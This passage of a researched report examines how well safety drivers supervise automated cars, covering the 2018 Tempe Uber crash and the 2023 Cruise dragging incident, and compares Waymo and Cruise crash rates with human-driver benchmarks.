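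Each participant sat at the wheel of a Volvo that followed another car at up to 70 km/h. The experimenters had told participants that the Volvo's automated system might not handle objects in the lane and that they had to step in when needed. The "system" was really a person hidden in the back seat, who drove flawlessly for 30 minutes. Then the car in front swerved out of the lane to reveal a garbage bag or a stationary dummy car about three seconds ahead. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning.

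Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle, although all but one of the 76 kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. The obstacle had also been briefly visible from a crest about 11 seconds before they reached it. None of the 21 braked, about half never steered, and about a third never touched the wheel. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no clear difference. Nine of the 30 who had to do so crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who did not have to.

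Drivers' expectations seem to have mattered more. Nearly all the drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. Of the 46 participants who reported high trust that the car would handle the obstacle, 21 crashed, while none of the other 30 did. But participants gave these ratings after the event, so crashing may have affected their answers.

*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied "silent" failures, in which the software misses a hazard and carries on as normal. In a simulator, 48 drivers each faced six of these failures, such as the software missing a pedestrian who stepped out from behind a parked vehicle. The drivers did not take over in 32 of the 218 cases in the results, or about 15%. On average, they acted only 1.1 seconds before the collision would have happened. They were much less likely to take over at night, and they acted about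 a second later when the hazard was hidden at first.

Some of the 85% who took over may have done so too late to avoid a crash. The simulator paused as soon as a driver steered or braked, and that counted as a success. But at 30 miles an hour, a car has to start braking hard at least 0.8 seconds before impact to stop in time.

People also react late when they drive themselves, so it helps to compare supervising with driving. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* did this in a simulator. When hazards developed, drivers supervising the automation began to respond later, and closer to a collision, than when they drove manually. Most had anticipated the hazards when driving manually.

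### Why rarer failures are harder to catch

Failures were far more common in these experiments than they are on the road. Wang and colleagues staged six failures in one drive, after a practice failure. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes a simulator study in which every automated drive included a failure that sent the car toward a motorcycle. People who have just seen the software fail have good reason to watch it closely.

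A professional safety driver may work for years before having to prevent or soften a collision. Waymo's 2019 data from Phoenix implied that a takeover prevented a contact or made it milder once every 210,000 miles. A driver averaging 20 miles an hour for four hours a day would need about 2,600 shifts, or more than ten years, to cover that distance. Takeovers of any kind happened once every two or three such shifts, so drivers did at least practise taking control.

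In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed research on how people supervise automation. Studies of industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation all found "automation complacency", meaning that people monitor a system less carefully than they should, usually because it seldom fails. People become worse at detecting failures as failures become rarer.

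Boredom is part of the explanation, but experience also teaches drivers to wait. Nearly all of Waymo's takeovers in 2019 would have ended without contact even if the driver had not intervened, so a safety driver who sees the car approach a stopped vehicle and expects it to brake is almost always right. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that this expectation delayed the high-trust drivers in their study. Someone who expects the car to brake will let an obstacle get closer before acting than someone who expects to do the braking, and by the time it is obvious that the car will not brake, it may be too late.

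### Professionals and ordinary owners

These experiments studied people supervising driver assistance, and their results may not apply to employees whose whole job is to watch the software. Companies can select and train their safety drivers, forbid phones, film them and dismiss those who break the rules, whereas car owners are usually just trying to get somewhere. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one owner admitted to not paying attention at first, and another, while listening to music or on a call, sometimes forgot to nudge the steering wheel as the car required.

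Shuttle operators and Tesla owners both learn where the software is weak. In *Autonomous Shuttle Operation for Vulnerable Populations* (2024), the operators of a self-driving shuttle learned to recognise patterns in its malfunctions and took over before they could cause an incident. Tesla owners interviewed for *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) said they learned to predict how their cars would behave. Some used the system only where they expected it to be predictable, and some needed time to adjust after a software update. This knowledge makes supervision safer, but it helps little with a failure nobody has seen before, and an update can make it outdated.

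Professional safety drivers have their own disadvantages. They may spend hours a day on the same route, so they see even more uneventful driving than owners do, and they have no destination of their own to keep them interested.

In Waymo's 2019 data, safety drivers prevented roughly 81% to 90% of about 30 real or simulated contacts, excluding rear-end collisions, which a person at the wheel can seldom prevent. The estimate is a range because the published counts leave out some details, and chance could easily move either figure by another ten percentage points. It also depends on Waymo's simulations being right. It can't be fairly compared with the result from the Swedish track, where 72% of drivers avoided the obstacle, because the situations were too different.

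### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo with one safety driver, had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The NTSB reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
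|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Saw no conflict with the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Assumed she was not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Assumed she was not moving |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and unknown | Predicted that she would stay put or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Assumed at first that she was not moving |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Planned to steer around her |
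| 1.2 | Bicycle | Recognised an emergency but held off braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow gradually |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time. But whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. Uber's engineers had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

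Three design decisions then kept the car from braking hard. Uber had programmed the software to wait one second after detecting an emergency, without alerting the operator, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. The software also limited its braking to about three quarters of what the car could manage. After the one-second wait, it would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision within that limit, not just to reduce the force of an impact.

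The third decision was to switch off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its emergency braking prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three, compared with 39 in the actual crash.

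That left the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. Video from inside the car showed her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked only afterwards.

According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The Swedish experiments suggest some caution about that conclusion, since a person who is watching may still wait for the car to brake. But even a skilled operator who looks away a third of the time will probably miss about a third of the failures that allow only a second or two to react.

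Little in Uber's earlier crash record pointed to this risk. In the preceding 18 months, its cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of these another vehicle had hit the Uber car. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, had never received a reprimand, and had earned a performance award a few months earlier. Uber could have checked the video from her car, but investigators found no sign that anyone had. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 other operators breaking its phone policy, even though it checked videos infrequently and usually only after somebody reported a problem.

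The NTSB identified the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and failure to address their complacency as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Its recommendations were mostly about oversight:

- NHTSA should require every company testing on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment, which was then voluntary. The agency should also evaluate these reports, including how each company monitors its operators.
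- Arizona should require companies to apply before testing, with a plan for managing crash risk and inattention, and have experts review each application. The NTSB asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same.
- Uber should finish setting up a formal safety management system.

### When the takeover causes the crash

A safety driver can also cause a crash that the software would have avoided. On 19 October 2018, a Waymo test car was driving itself at about 21 miles an hour in Mountain View, California, when a car on its left began to move into the Waymo's lane to get around a truck. The test driver took over and steered into the lane on the right. A motorcyclist had just entered that lane to overtake and collided with the Waymo's rear corner. The rider went to hospital with injuries, according to the *Report of Traffic Collision Involving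 an Autonomous Vehicle* (2018) that Waymo filed with the California DMV.

In *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018), Waymo said that its driver had not seen the motorcycle but that the software had been tracking it. In Waymo's simulation, the software slowed down and shifted slightly within its lane, avoiding both vehicles. This is plausible, because a system that sees in every direction has an advantage over a person looking at the car on the left. But Waymo had an interest in the result.

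Other cases are harder to judge. One of Uber's 37 incidents began when an oncoming vehicle entered the test car's lane. The operator took over, steered away and hit a parked car, which may well have been better than a head-on collision. In August 2016, a test car from what is now Waymo was already braking for a pedestrian when its driver took over and braked too, and a vehicle changing lanes hit it from behind. Waymo (2016) described the driver's braking as firm but ordinary, so the car might have been hit even without the takeover.

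A supervised crash record can therefore make the software look safer than it is, because safety drivers prevent some crashes, or less safe, because their mistakes cause others. Waymo's 2019 figures suggest that the first effect is larger. According to its simulations, safety drivers prevented about 4.4 contacts per million miles. They took over at least 4,700 times in that distance, so they would have done more harm than good only if more than about one takeover in 1,100 had caused a contact. That seems unlikely, because the drivers were trained and most takeovers were routine.

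As the software improves, safety drivers have fewer crashes to prevent, but their takeovers can still cause harm. If the software became ten times safer and drivers took over just as often, one harmful takeover in 11,000 would cancel out the benefit of having them. With good enough software, a nervous safety driver could make the car more dangerous.

Waymo ticked "Conventional Mode" in its report on the motorcycle collision because the test driver was steering at impact. A count of only autonomous-mode crashes therefore omits it. Omitting it is reasonable for judging the software alone, if the count also includes crashes that safety drivers prevented, but wrong for judging whether the testing was safe. The motorcyclist would not have been hurt without the takeover.

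### What companies do to keep drivers alert

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the Tempe crash and resumed in December 2018 with new rules, which the NTSB describes in detail. The company required at least 30 hours of new instruction on topics including emergency manoeuvres and distracted driving. It cut the maximum time at the wheel from ten hours to four per shift, with a break after two. It also installed a camera that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds.

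Uber also went back to two people per car. Until autumn 2017, one operator watched the road while another logged events on a laptop. The company then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. At the time of the Tempe crash, other developers such as Cruise were using two people, according to Fortune (2019).

The NTSB judged that the second operator and the camera began to address the failings it had found. But the evidence for each measure is indirect, because the NTSB had no measurements of how many more failures Uber's drivers then caught.

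Training can teach people how to react, but it may not make them expect a failure. The Tempe operator had completed three weeks of training, including closed-course exercises on watching for jaywalkers, with motorised dummies as pedestrians. Classroom instruction on the system's limits did not prevent crashes on the Swedish track either. Practising with a car that fails to brake might work better. Wang and colleagues gave every participant one such failure beforehand, but they had no unpractised group for comparison, so they could not tell whether it helped.

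Shorter shifts should reduce fatigue, but complacency can set in much sooner than fatigue does. The Tempe operator had been driving for about 45 minutes that evening, and the NTSB ruled out fatigue as a factor. The Swedish drivers crashed after half an hour.

There is better evidence for cameras. On the Swedish track, reminders based on where drivers were looking kept most people's eyes on the road, but 28% still crashed. Pipkorn and colleagues also cite a related analysis, which found that drivers who looked at the road less or responded slowly to reminders in the half-hour before the obstacle appeared were more likely to crash. A company could use its cameras to identify such drivers and retrain them or take them off the road. Cameras would probably have caught the Tempe operator within minutes if anyone had been watching the footage. But they cannot show whether a driver looking at an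 obstacle understands that the car will not stop.

In theory, a second person could help a great deal. If two people each missed 20% of failures independently, only 4% would get past both. In practice their misses are not independent, because both have seen the car brake correctly thousands of times and may wait for it to do so again. The person in the passenger seat can usually act only by warning the driver, which takes time. The main benefit may be that having a colleague in the car discourages the driver from distractions such as watching television.

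Displays can also draw boxes around what the software has detected, so that drivers can see when it has missed a pedestrian. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, these boxes made drivers more aware of the situation, and more aware drivers took over more often. But the type of display had no statistically significant effect of its own on whether drivers took over, and the study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

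Uber also made changes that did not depend on anyone's attention. It kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay, and limited its test cars to 25 miles an hour, which cut their stopping distance to about a third of what it had been in Tempe. It also confined testing to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. These precautions made each test mile much safer for the public but weaker evidence of how the software would drive alone at 45 miles an hour.

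## Crash rates with and without a safety driver compared directly

If safety drivers prevent many crashes, a fleet should crash more often after they leave, unless its software has improved. To check this, researchers need crash counts and mileage for driving with and without safety drivers, preferably on the same streets. Chen and Shladover made this comparison for San Francisco, where Waymo and Cruise had driverless cars on the road by late 2022.

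### San Francisco from 2020 to 2023

The supervised cars in the study belonged to Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and Lyft and drove between December 2019 and November 2022. The driverless cars belonged to Waymo and Cruise and drove between March 2022 and August 2023. For human drivers, Chen and Shladover used Uber trips within the city in 2020. Cruise had separate permits for free and paid rides, so it has two rows in the table. The intervals in the last column are not from the study; they assume that crashes occur independently and at a steady rate.

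| Fleet | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, human drivers | 139 million | 2,158 | 15.5 | 15 to 16 |
| Four companies, with safety drivers | 9.21 million | 145 | 15.7 | 13 to 19 |
| Waymo, driverless | 0.99 million | 14 | 14.1 | 8 to 24 |
| Cruise, driverless, free rides | 0.46 million | 27 | 58.6 | 39 to 85 |
| Cruise, driverless, paid rides | 0.27 million | 17 | 63.9 | 37 to 102 |
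| Cruise, driverless, combined | 0.73 million | 44 | 60.5 | 44 to 81 |

With safety drivers aboard, the cars crashed almost exactly as often as Uber's drivers. Without safety drivers, Waymo's cars did about as well, but Cruise's crashed nearly four times as often. The supervised group included cars from both companies, and from its pooled rate alone, one might have expected driverless cars to do about as well or a little worse.

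Perhaps Cruise's supervised cars already crashed more often than Waymo's, and pooling the companies' data hid the difference. Or perhaps Cruise's safety drivers were preventing crashes that its software could not avoid alone, which would not show up in a supervised crash rate. Chen and Shladover do not give supervised rates for each company, so their results are compatible with either explanation.

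Waymo's result doesn't show that removing the safety driver made no difference. With only 14 driverless crashes, the true driverless crash rate could have been anywhere from half the supervised rate to 50% above it. Counting all crashes is also a poor way to detect a safety driver's effect, because the automated car was standing still in half of the 145 supervised crashes.

The supervised rate also depends on whether crashes that followed a late takeover are counted. In 26 of the 145 crashes, the safety driver had switched the software off just before impact. Chen and Shladover counted these because the software had been driving until then. Leaving them out would have lowered the rate to 12.9 crashes per million miles.

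The comparison with Uber is weaker still. Companies had to report every automated crash to NHTSA, however minor, while Uber drivers may not have reported all of theirs, so the human rate is probably too low. On the other hand, driverless cars did more of their driving at night, when fewer people are out. Chen and Shladover conclude that the samples are too small to show whether automated cars were safer than human drivers in San Francisco. Chance does not plausibly explain Cruise's high rate, though, because its interval is far from those of the other fleets.

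A more likely explanation is that the crashes and the miles did not cover the same driving. The driverless mileage came from reports to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, and covered only driving under its permits. Many of the crash records came from NHTSA's national file, so a driverless car that crashed on a test run outside those permits could add to the crash count without adding to the mileage.

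The missing mileage seems to be large. Cruise (2023) reported a million driverless miles by February 2023, nearly all in San Francisco, while Chen and Shladover count only 727,000 for Cruise through August. The journalist Timothy Lee, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Driverless Cars May Already Be Safer Than Human Drivers*, counted more than 4 million driverless miles by the two companies in the city since the start of 2023. Chen and Shladover count 1.7 million for both companies over a longer period. The study's driverless crash rates for both companies may therefore be too high.

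Cruise itself listed 36 collisions in its first million driverless miles, which gives an interval of 25 to 50 per million. That is still clearly above the supervised rate, but about 2.3 times as high instead of the nearly four times in the table. The study's main finding about Cruise therefore probably holds.

### Insurance claims against Waymo

Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, worked with Waymo on a comparison that avoids some of these problems. *Comparative Safety Performance of Autonomous- and Human Drivers* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2023) counted liability claims from Waymo's driving around Phoenix and San Francisco between January 2018 and August 2023. It included only claims that had led, or probably would lead, to a payment, which usually means Waymo was at least partly responsible. A crash in which a stopped Waymo car was hit from behind would seldom count.

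The analysis also separated the miles by who was driving. A crash counted as supervised if the software had been on at any time in the five seconds before impact, even if the safety driver had since taken over.

| Who was driving | Miles | Property claims per million miles (95% interval) | Injury claims per million miles (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's trained drivers, by hand | 14.4 million | 2.22 (1.52 to 3.13) | 0.55 (0.24 to 1.09) |
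| Software with a safety driver | 35.2 million | 0.17 (0.06 to 0.37) | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.25) |
| Software alone | 3.87 million | 0.78 (0.16 to 2.27) | 0 (0 to 0.95) |

Human drivers insured in the same areas had 3.2 to 3.3 property claims and 1.0 to 1.1 injury claims per million miles, depending on how Waymo split its miles between the two cities.

Property claims were 4.6 times as frequent without a safety driver as with one. The rates imply only three driverless claims and six supervised ones, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.7 to 21. If the true rates were equal, driverless miles would still account for at least three of the nine claims about one time in twenty. The result is suggestive, but one more claim in either group would change it noticeably.

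If the safety driver were the only difference, the ratio would imply that safety drivers prevented 78% of the crashes that would otherwise have led to property claims. The real figure may have been higher. Waymo removed its safety drivers only after years of improving the software, so the software was probably worse on average in the supervised miles than in the driverless ones.

The absence of driverless injury claims is good evidence that the driverless claim rate is below the human baseline, at which we would expect about four claims in that distance. It is almost no evidence about the effect of removing the safety driver, because even at the supervised rate we would expect only a third of a claim.

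The software and a safety driver together had fewer property claims per mile than either had alone. Waymo's trained drivers had 13 times as many when they drove by hand as when they supervised the software, though Waymo used the manual driving to collect data and may have done it on different roads. People and software make different mistakes, so each can make up for some of the other's. Di Lillo and colleagues acknowledge that the supervised claims reflect the performance of both.

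The study nevertheless combines all 39.1 million automated miles and reports 93% fewer property claims than for human drivers. A safety driver was aboard for nine tenths of those miles. For the driverless miles alone, the reduction was 76%.

The study has other weaknesses. Half of its authors worked for Waymo, and Chen and Shladover criticise it for estimating how far insured people drove and for combining data from two very different cities. With more driverless miles, the rates have since moved closer together. NBC Bay Area reports nine property claims and two injury claims over 25.3 million driverless miles through July 2024, or 0.36 and 0.08 claims per million miles.

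### Cruise's first million driverless miles

In 2023, Cruise announced that over their first million driverless miles, its cars had been in 54% fewer collisions than human drivers. That September, it raised the figure to 65% (Cruise, *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco*, 2023) after comparing the same million miles with a new human benchmark.

Cruise first estimated that ride-hail drivers in San Francisco had about 50 collisions per million miles. Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* revised this to 64.9. With either benchmark, the percentages imply about 23 collisions by Cruise's cars, although the company had listed 36. The other 13 were presumably too slight for the instruments in the human-driven cars to detect, since Cruise adjusted for the difference in detection.

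The benchmark came from 5.6 million miles driven between 2016 and 2018 in cars that research institutes at the University of Michigan and Virginia Tech monitored with onboard instruments. Using instruments was sensible because many small crashes go unreported. The Michigan fleet had 36.2 crashes per million miles, and the smaller but more precisely instrumented Virginia Tech fleet had 50.5. Cruise then used a statistical model to combine them into a figure higher than either, assuming that each institute had missed crashes the other could detect.

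Chen and Shladover think this could have counted some crashes twice when records of the same crash did not match exactly. They also object that the researchers had high confidence in a lower rate for a small part of the city but used a higher one for the whole city.

The choice of benchmark determines whether Cruise looks better or worse than a human driver. Its cars had 23 collisions per million miles, 65% fewer than the 64.9 benchmark but almost 50% more than Uber's 15.5. The true comparison is probably somewhere between the two, because Uber's figure omits crashes that drivers did not report and Cruise's may include some that never happened.

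Cruise's other claims relied on even fewer events. It reported 94% fewer collisions in which its car was the main contributor, which implies that its cars had about two such collisions. Cruise assumed for the benchmark that human drivers were mainly responsible for half of their crashes. It also reported 74% fewer collisions with a meaningful risk of injury, which implies about three for its cars. With so few collisions, the true reduction could have been as small as 25% or as large as 95%, even if the benchmark was exact.

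### The crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in a San Francisco crosswalk, throwing the pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but also hit the pedestrian, then stopped. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car's software misclassified the impact as a side collision and tried to pull over. The car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet, reaching 7 miles an hour. The Los Angeles Times' *General Motors recalls all Cruise robotaxis after one dragged a pedestrian* (2023) described the pedestrian's injuries as critical.

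Cruise met with California's DMV the next day and showed it a video that ended when the car first stopped. In its suspension order, California DMV (2023) wrote that Cruise had not disclosed the car's second movement and that the DMV had learned of it from another agency. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service because it judged the cars unsafe and because Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit for testing with a safety driver (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023).

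Two days later, Cruise paused its driverless fleet. It then recalled the collision-detection software in all 950 of its driverless systems and installed the corrected version in its supervised test cars first.

The crash exposed a dangerous fault in Cruise's software, and Cruise's failure to disclose it gave the department a reason to distrust the company's other statements. The department did not find that Cruise's cars injured people more often than human drivers do. One crash cannot establish that, and a human driver had caused the first impact.

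### What a million miles could have revealed

A million driverless miles was enough to estimate roughly how often Cruise's cars had minor collisions, and it could also expose particular faults. In the one crash with a reported injury, a Cruise car was turning left when a speeding car went straight from a turn-only lane and hit it. Police held the other driver responsible, but Cruise still changed its software and issued a recall.

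The distance was too short to measure an injury rate. At the national rate of reported injuries that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would average less than one injury per million miles, so one injury was neither reassuring nor alarming.

The fault behind the October crash was rarer still. Cruise estimated that it could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, the chance of such a collision in the first million miles was between 1% and 10%. In *Autonomous Vehicle Policy Issues*, a presentation dated the day of the suspension, Koopman (2023) said that each company had driven about 5 million miles in San Francisco and argued that proving safety would take more than 100 million. In 5 million miles, the chance of such a collision would have been only 5% to 39%.

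More supervised miles might not have exposed the fault either. A safety driver who had just seen a pedestrian disappear under the car would almost certainly have kept it stopped, so the record would contain a collision but no dragging. A counterfactual simulation like Waymo's would also have missed the dragging, because it ends at the first impact. Cruise could have found the fault by staging such a collision on a test track or in simulation and letting the software continue afterwards, but only if someone had thought of that test.

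### Why such comparisons are rare

NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not mileage. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), gives crash rates only for Waymo's driverless cars, because Waymo publishes their mileage voluntarily. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 89 crashes between 2021 and 2024 that a person would probably have reported to the police. Of these, 64 happened in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.3 per million. The other 25 happened under supervision, and nobody outside Waymo can calculate a rate for them without the matching mileage. The same is true of 50 crashes involving Cruise.

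Crash counts alone can be misleading. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) shows that, in NHTSA's data on cars and other light vehicles, the share of automated-vehicle crashes with no safety driver aboard rose from 5% in 2021 to 89% in the first half of 2025. Driverless mileage grew greatly over the same period, so the share could have risen even if removing the driver had made every mile safer.

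It can be hard to tell which crashes were driverless, because companies report the operator differently. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that Waymo entered "None" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. In the federal data for 2021 to 2024, 456 crashes list "None", all but one of them Waymo's. Adding the crashes that list a remote operator brings the total to 576, but a person may have been steering some of those cars from a distance.

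California was an exception because its agencies collected mileage for driving with and without a safety driver, though not all of it and not in one place. To isolate the safety driver's effect, researchers would need crashes and miles for both kinds of driving, broken down by company, month, area and software version.

IIHS has asked NHTSA to make companies disclose their mileage, and Waymo supports better reporting. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (July 2026) reported that federal legislation on autonomous vehicles was still stalled. A mileage requirement would help only if companies had to report supervised and driverless miles separately.

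## Driverless crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so researchers can calculate how often its cars crash without a safety driver and compare that rate with the rate for human drivers. They don't have to estimate how many crashes safety drivers prevented. The human rate is harder to measure, because people report their crashes much less thoroughly than Waymo is required to.

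An early study by Kusano and colleagues covered 7.1 million driverless miles. According to Jang's summary, Waymo's cars had 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers and 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

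Swiss Re and Waymo's second study of insurance claims covered 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo reports 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general. But Waymo had only two injury claims, so the true reduction in injury claims could have been as small as about 70%. Waymo's cars are newer than most, which could explain part of the gap, so the study also compared them with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Against this newer group, Waymo had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) notes that the newer group includes cars with modern driver assistance.

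### How to build a fair human benchmark

Until June 2025, federal rules required Waymo to report even a tiny scratch. In 41% of its reported crashes, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile an hour, and human drivers seldom report crashes that minor.

Waymo compares its driverless cars with human drivers on outcomes that appear in the crash records of both, such as reported injuries and airbag deployments. An injury to anyone in the crash counts, including pedestrians and people in other cars.

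About 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo divides the police-reported injury crash rate for human drivers by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. This correction is based on national estimates and may not be right for each city. Without it, the latest reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, because it has no estimate of how many airbag crashes go unreported and people rarely fail to report the most serious crashes.

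The human benchmark must also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. Waymo's rate is calculated like each driver's, because it counts every crash involving a Waymo vehicle but only the miles Waymo drove. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo's rate with the lower figure would overstate its crash rate relative to human drivers by about 75%.

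Human crash rates are difficult to match to the roads that driverless cars use. Waymo uses crash and mileage data for human-driven passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways, and weights each part of a county by how much Waymo's cars drive there. Suppose people crash six times per million miles in a city centre and twice in the suburbs. If they do 30% of their driving in the centre, their average is 3.2 crashes per million miles. A robotaxi fleet that does 80% of its driving in the centre should be compared with a human rate of 5.2.

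The weighting doesn't account for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, when robotaxis are often busy, so this omission probably makes Waymo look worse in the comparison than it should.

The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, which makes it appropriate for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary traffic. A crash rate below that benchmark doesn't show that the cars drive as well as a sober, attentive person, and Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for such drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that a lower crash rate than human drivers does not by itself make a robotaxi service "safe".

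### Waymo's record through June 2026

The latest data cover 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The approximate crash counts in the table follow from the reductions Waymo publishes. The intervals were calculated separately and account for chance in Waymo's crash counts but not for errors in the benchmark.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
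|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63% to 92% |

Each of these reductions would be extremely unlikely if Waymo's cars were no safer than the benchmark, even the serious-injury result, which depends on just three crashes. But the intervals are narrow only because they are calculated as if the benchmark were exact. An error in the benchmark could change the 82% figure by much more than three percentage points.

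The improvement varies widely by type of crash. At the human rate, Waymo would have had 404 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but it had 15. It had two single-vehicle injury crashes instead of 72. Rear-end injury crashes were only 48% lower, at 88 instead of 169, and make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The software can do much less about being hit from behind, as was also the case in the supervised record from Phoenix.

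Airbag deployments follow a similar pattern. Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were 82% less frequent for Waymo than for human drivers, and crashes that set off the Waymo's own airbags were 95% less frequent. So in most of Waymo's remaining airbag crashes, the airbag went off only in another vehicle. This would be expected if other drivers were running into the back of Waymos, because a frontal impact is more likely to set off an airbag than a rear impact.

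These miles come from many software versions, so the total could hide an update that made the cars less safe. In its first 71.1 million miles, Waymo reported 34 crashes with an airbag deployment, or 0.48 per million miles. In the 200 million miles since, it has had about 46, or 0.23 per million. Changes in the mix of cities or in Waymo's counting rules may explain some of the drop. Still, there is no sign that safety got worse as the fleet grew, although a bad release that lasted a few weeks could easily go unnoticed in totals this large.

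### The Insurance Institute's check

Teoh and colleagues at IIHS published the main independent check in July 2026. They removed the Waymo crashes that a person would not have reported, rather than adjusting the human crash rate for unreported crashes.

The study started with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024, covering all companies with Level 4 vehicles. Removing duplicates left 977 separate incidents. The study excluded 239 of these because the car was not on a public road, the software was not driving, or the event did not amount to a crash, such as a parking gate arm coming down on a car. It also excluded two incidents with no usable description, which left 736.

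The three authors then read the companies' descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the vehicles' expensive sensors and well-known company names. They accepted a judgement if two of the three agreed, and discussed the remaining cases. An airbag deployment always counted as reportable, but a complaint of pain from somebody who then left the scene usually did not. They judged 80 incidents reportable and 79 "maybe" reportable, and counted both groups.

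Of these 159 crashes, 89 involved a Waymo. The 25 supervised ones are excluded because there is no matching mileage for them. The other 64 happened over almost exactly 50 million driverless miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 crashes per million miles, again excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, with an interval of 60% to 75%.

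The result depends on the authors' judgement of which incidents were serious enough to report. They considered 308 incidents involving Waymo's driverless cars too minor, but about 139 of those would have to be reportable for Waymo's rate to match the human one. If the authors had counted only the 25 driverless Waymo crashes they were sure about, Waymo's rate would have been 88% lower than the human rate.

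Teoh and colleagues found signs of police involvement in the federal data for 68% of the crashes they judged reportable, 42% of those they judged possibly reportable and 16% of the rest. They take this as evidence that their method was conservative, but the last group was large. Across all three groups, police were involved in about 180 incidents, more than the 159 they counted. If Waymo's driverless count rose in the same proportion, the reduction would be 64%. Even this small adjustment may be too large, because police may be more likely to turn up when the car is a robotaxi.

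The study's judgements and its data on human drivers are independent of Waymo, but Waymo supplied the mileage and crash descriptions for its own vehicles. Two of the three authors had also worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist of good practice for such studies. None of that makes the result unreliable, but the study cannot rule out errors in Waymo's records.

### Why San Francisco looks so different in the two analyses

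The IIHS study's results are fairly close to Waymo's for Phoenix and Los Angeles but not for San Francisco. The table gives crashes per million miles for Waymo and then for human drivers. The two analyses cover different periods and kinds of crash, so only the percentages are comparable.

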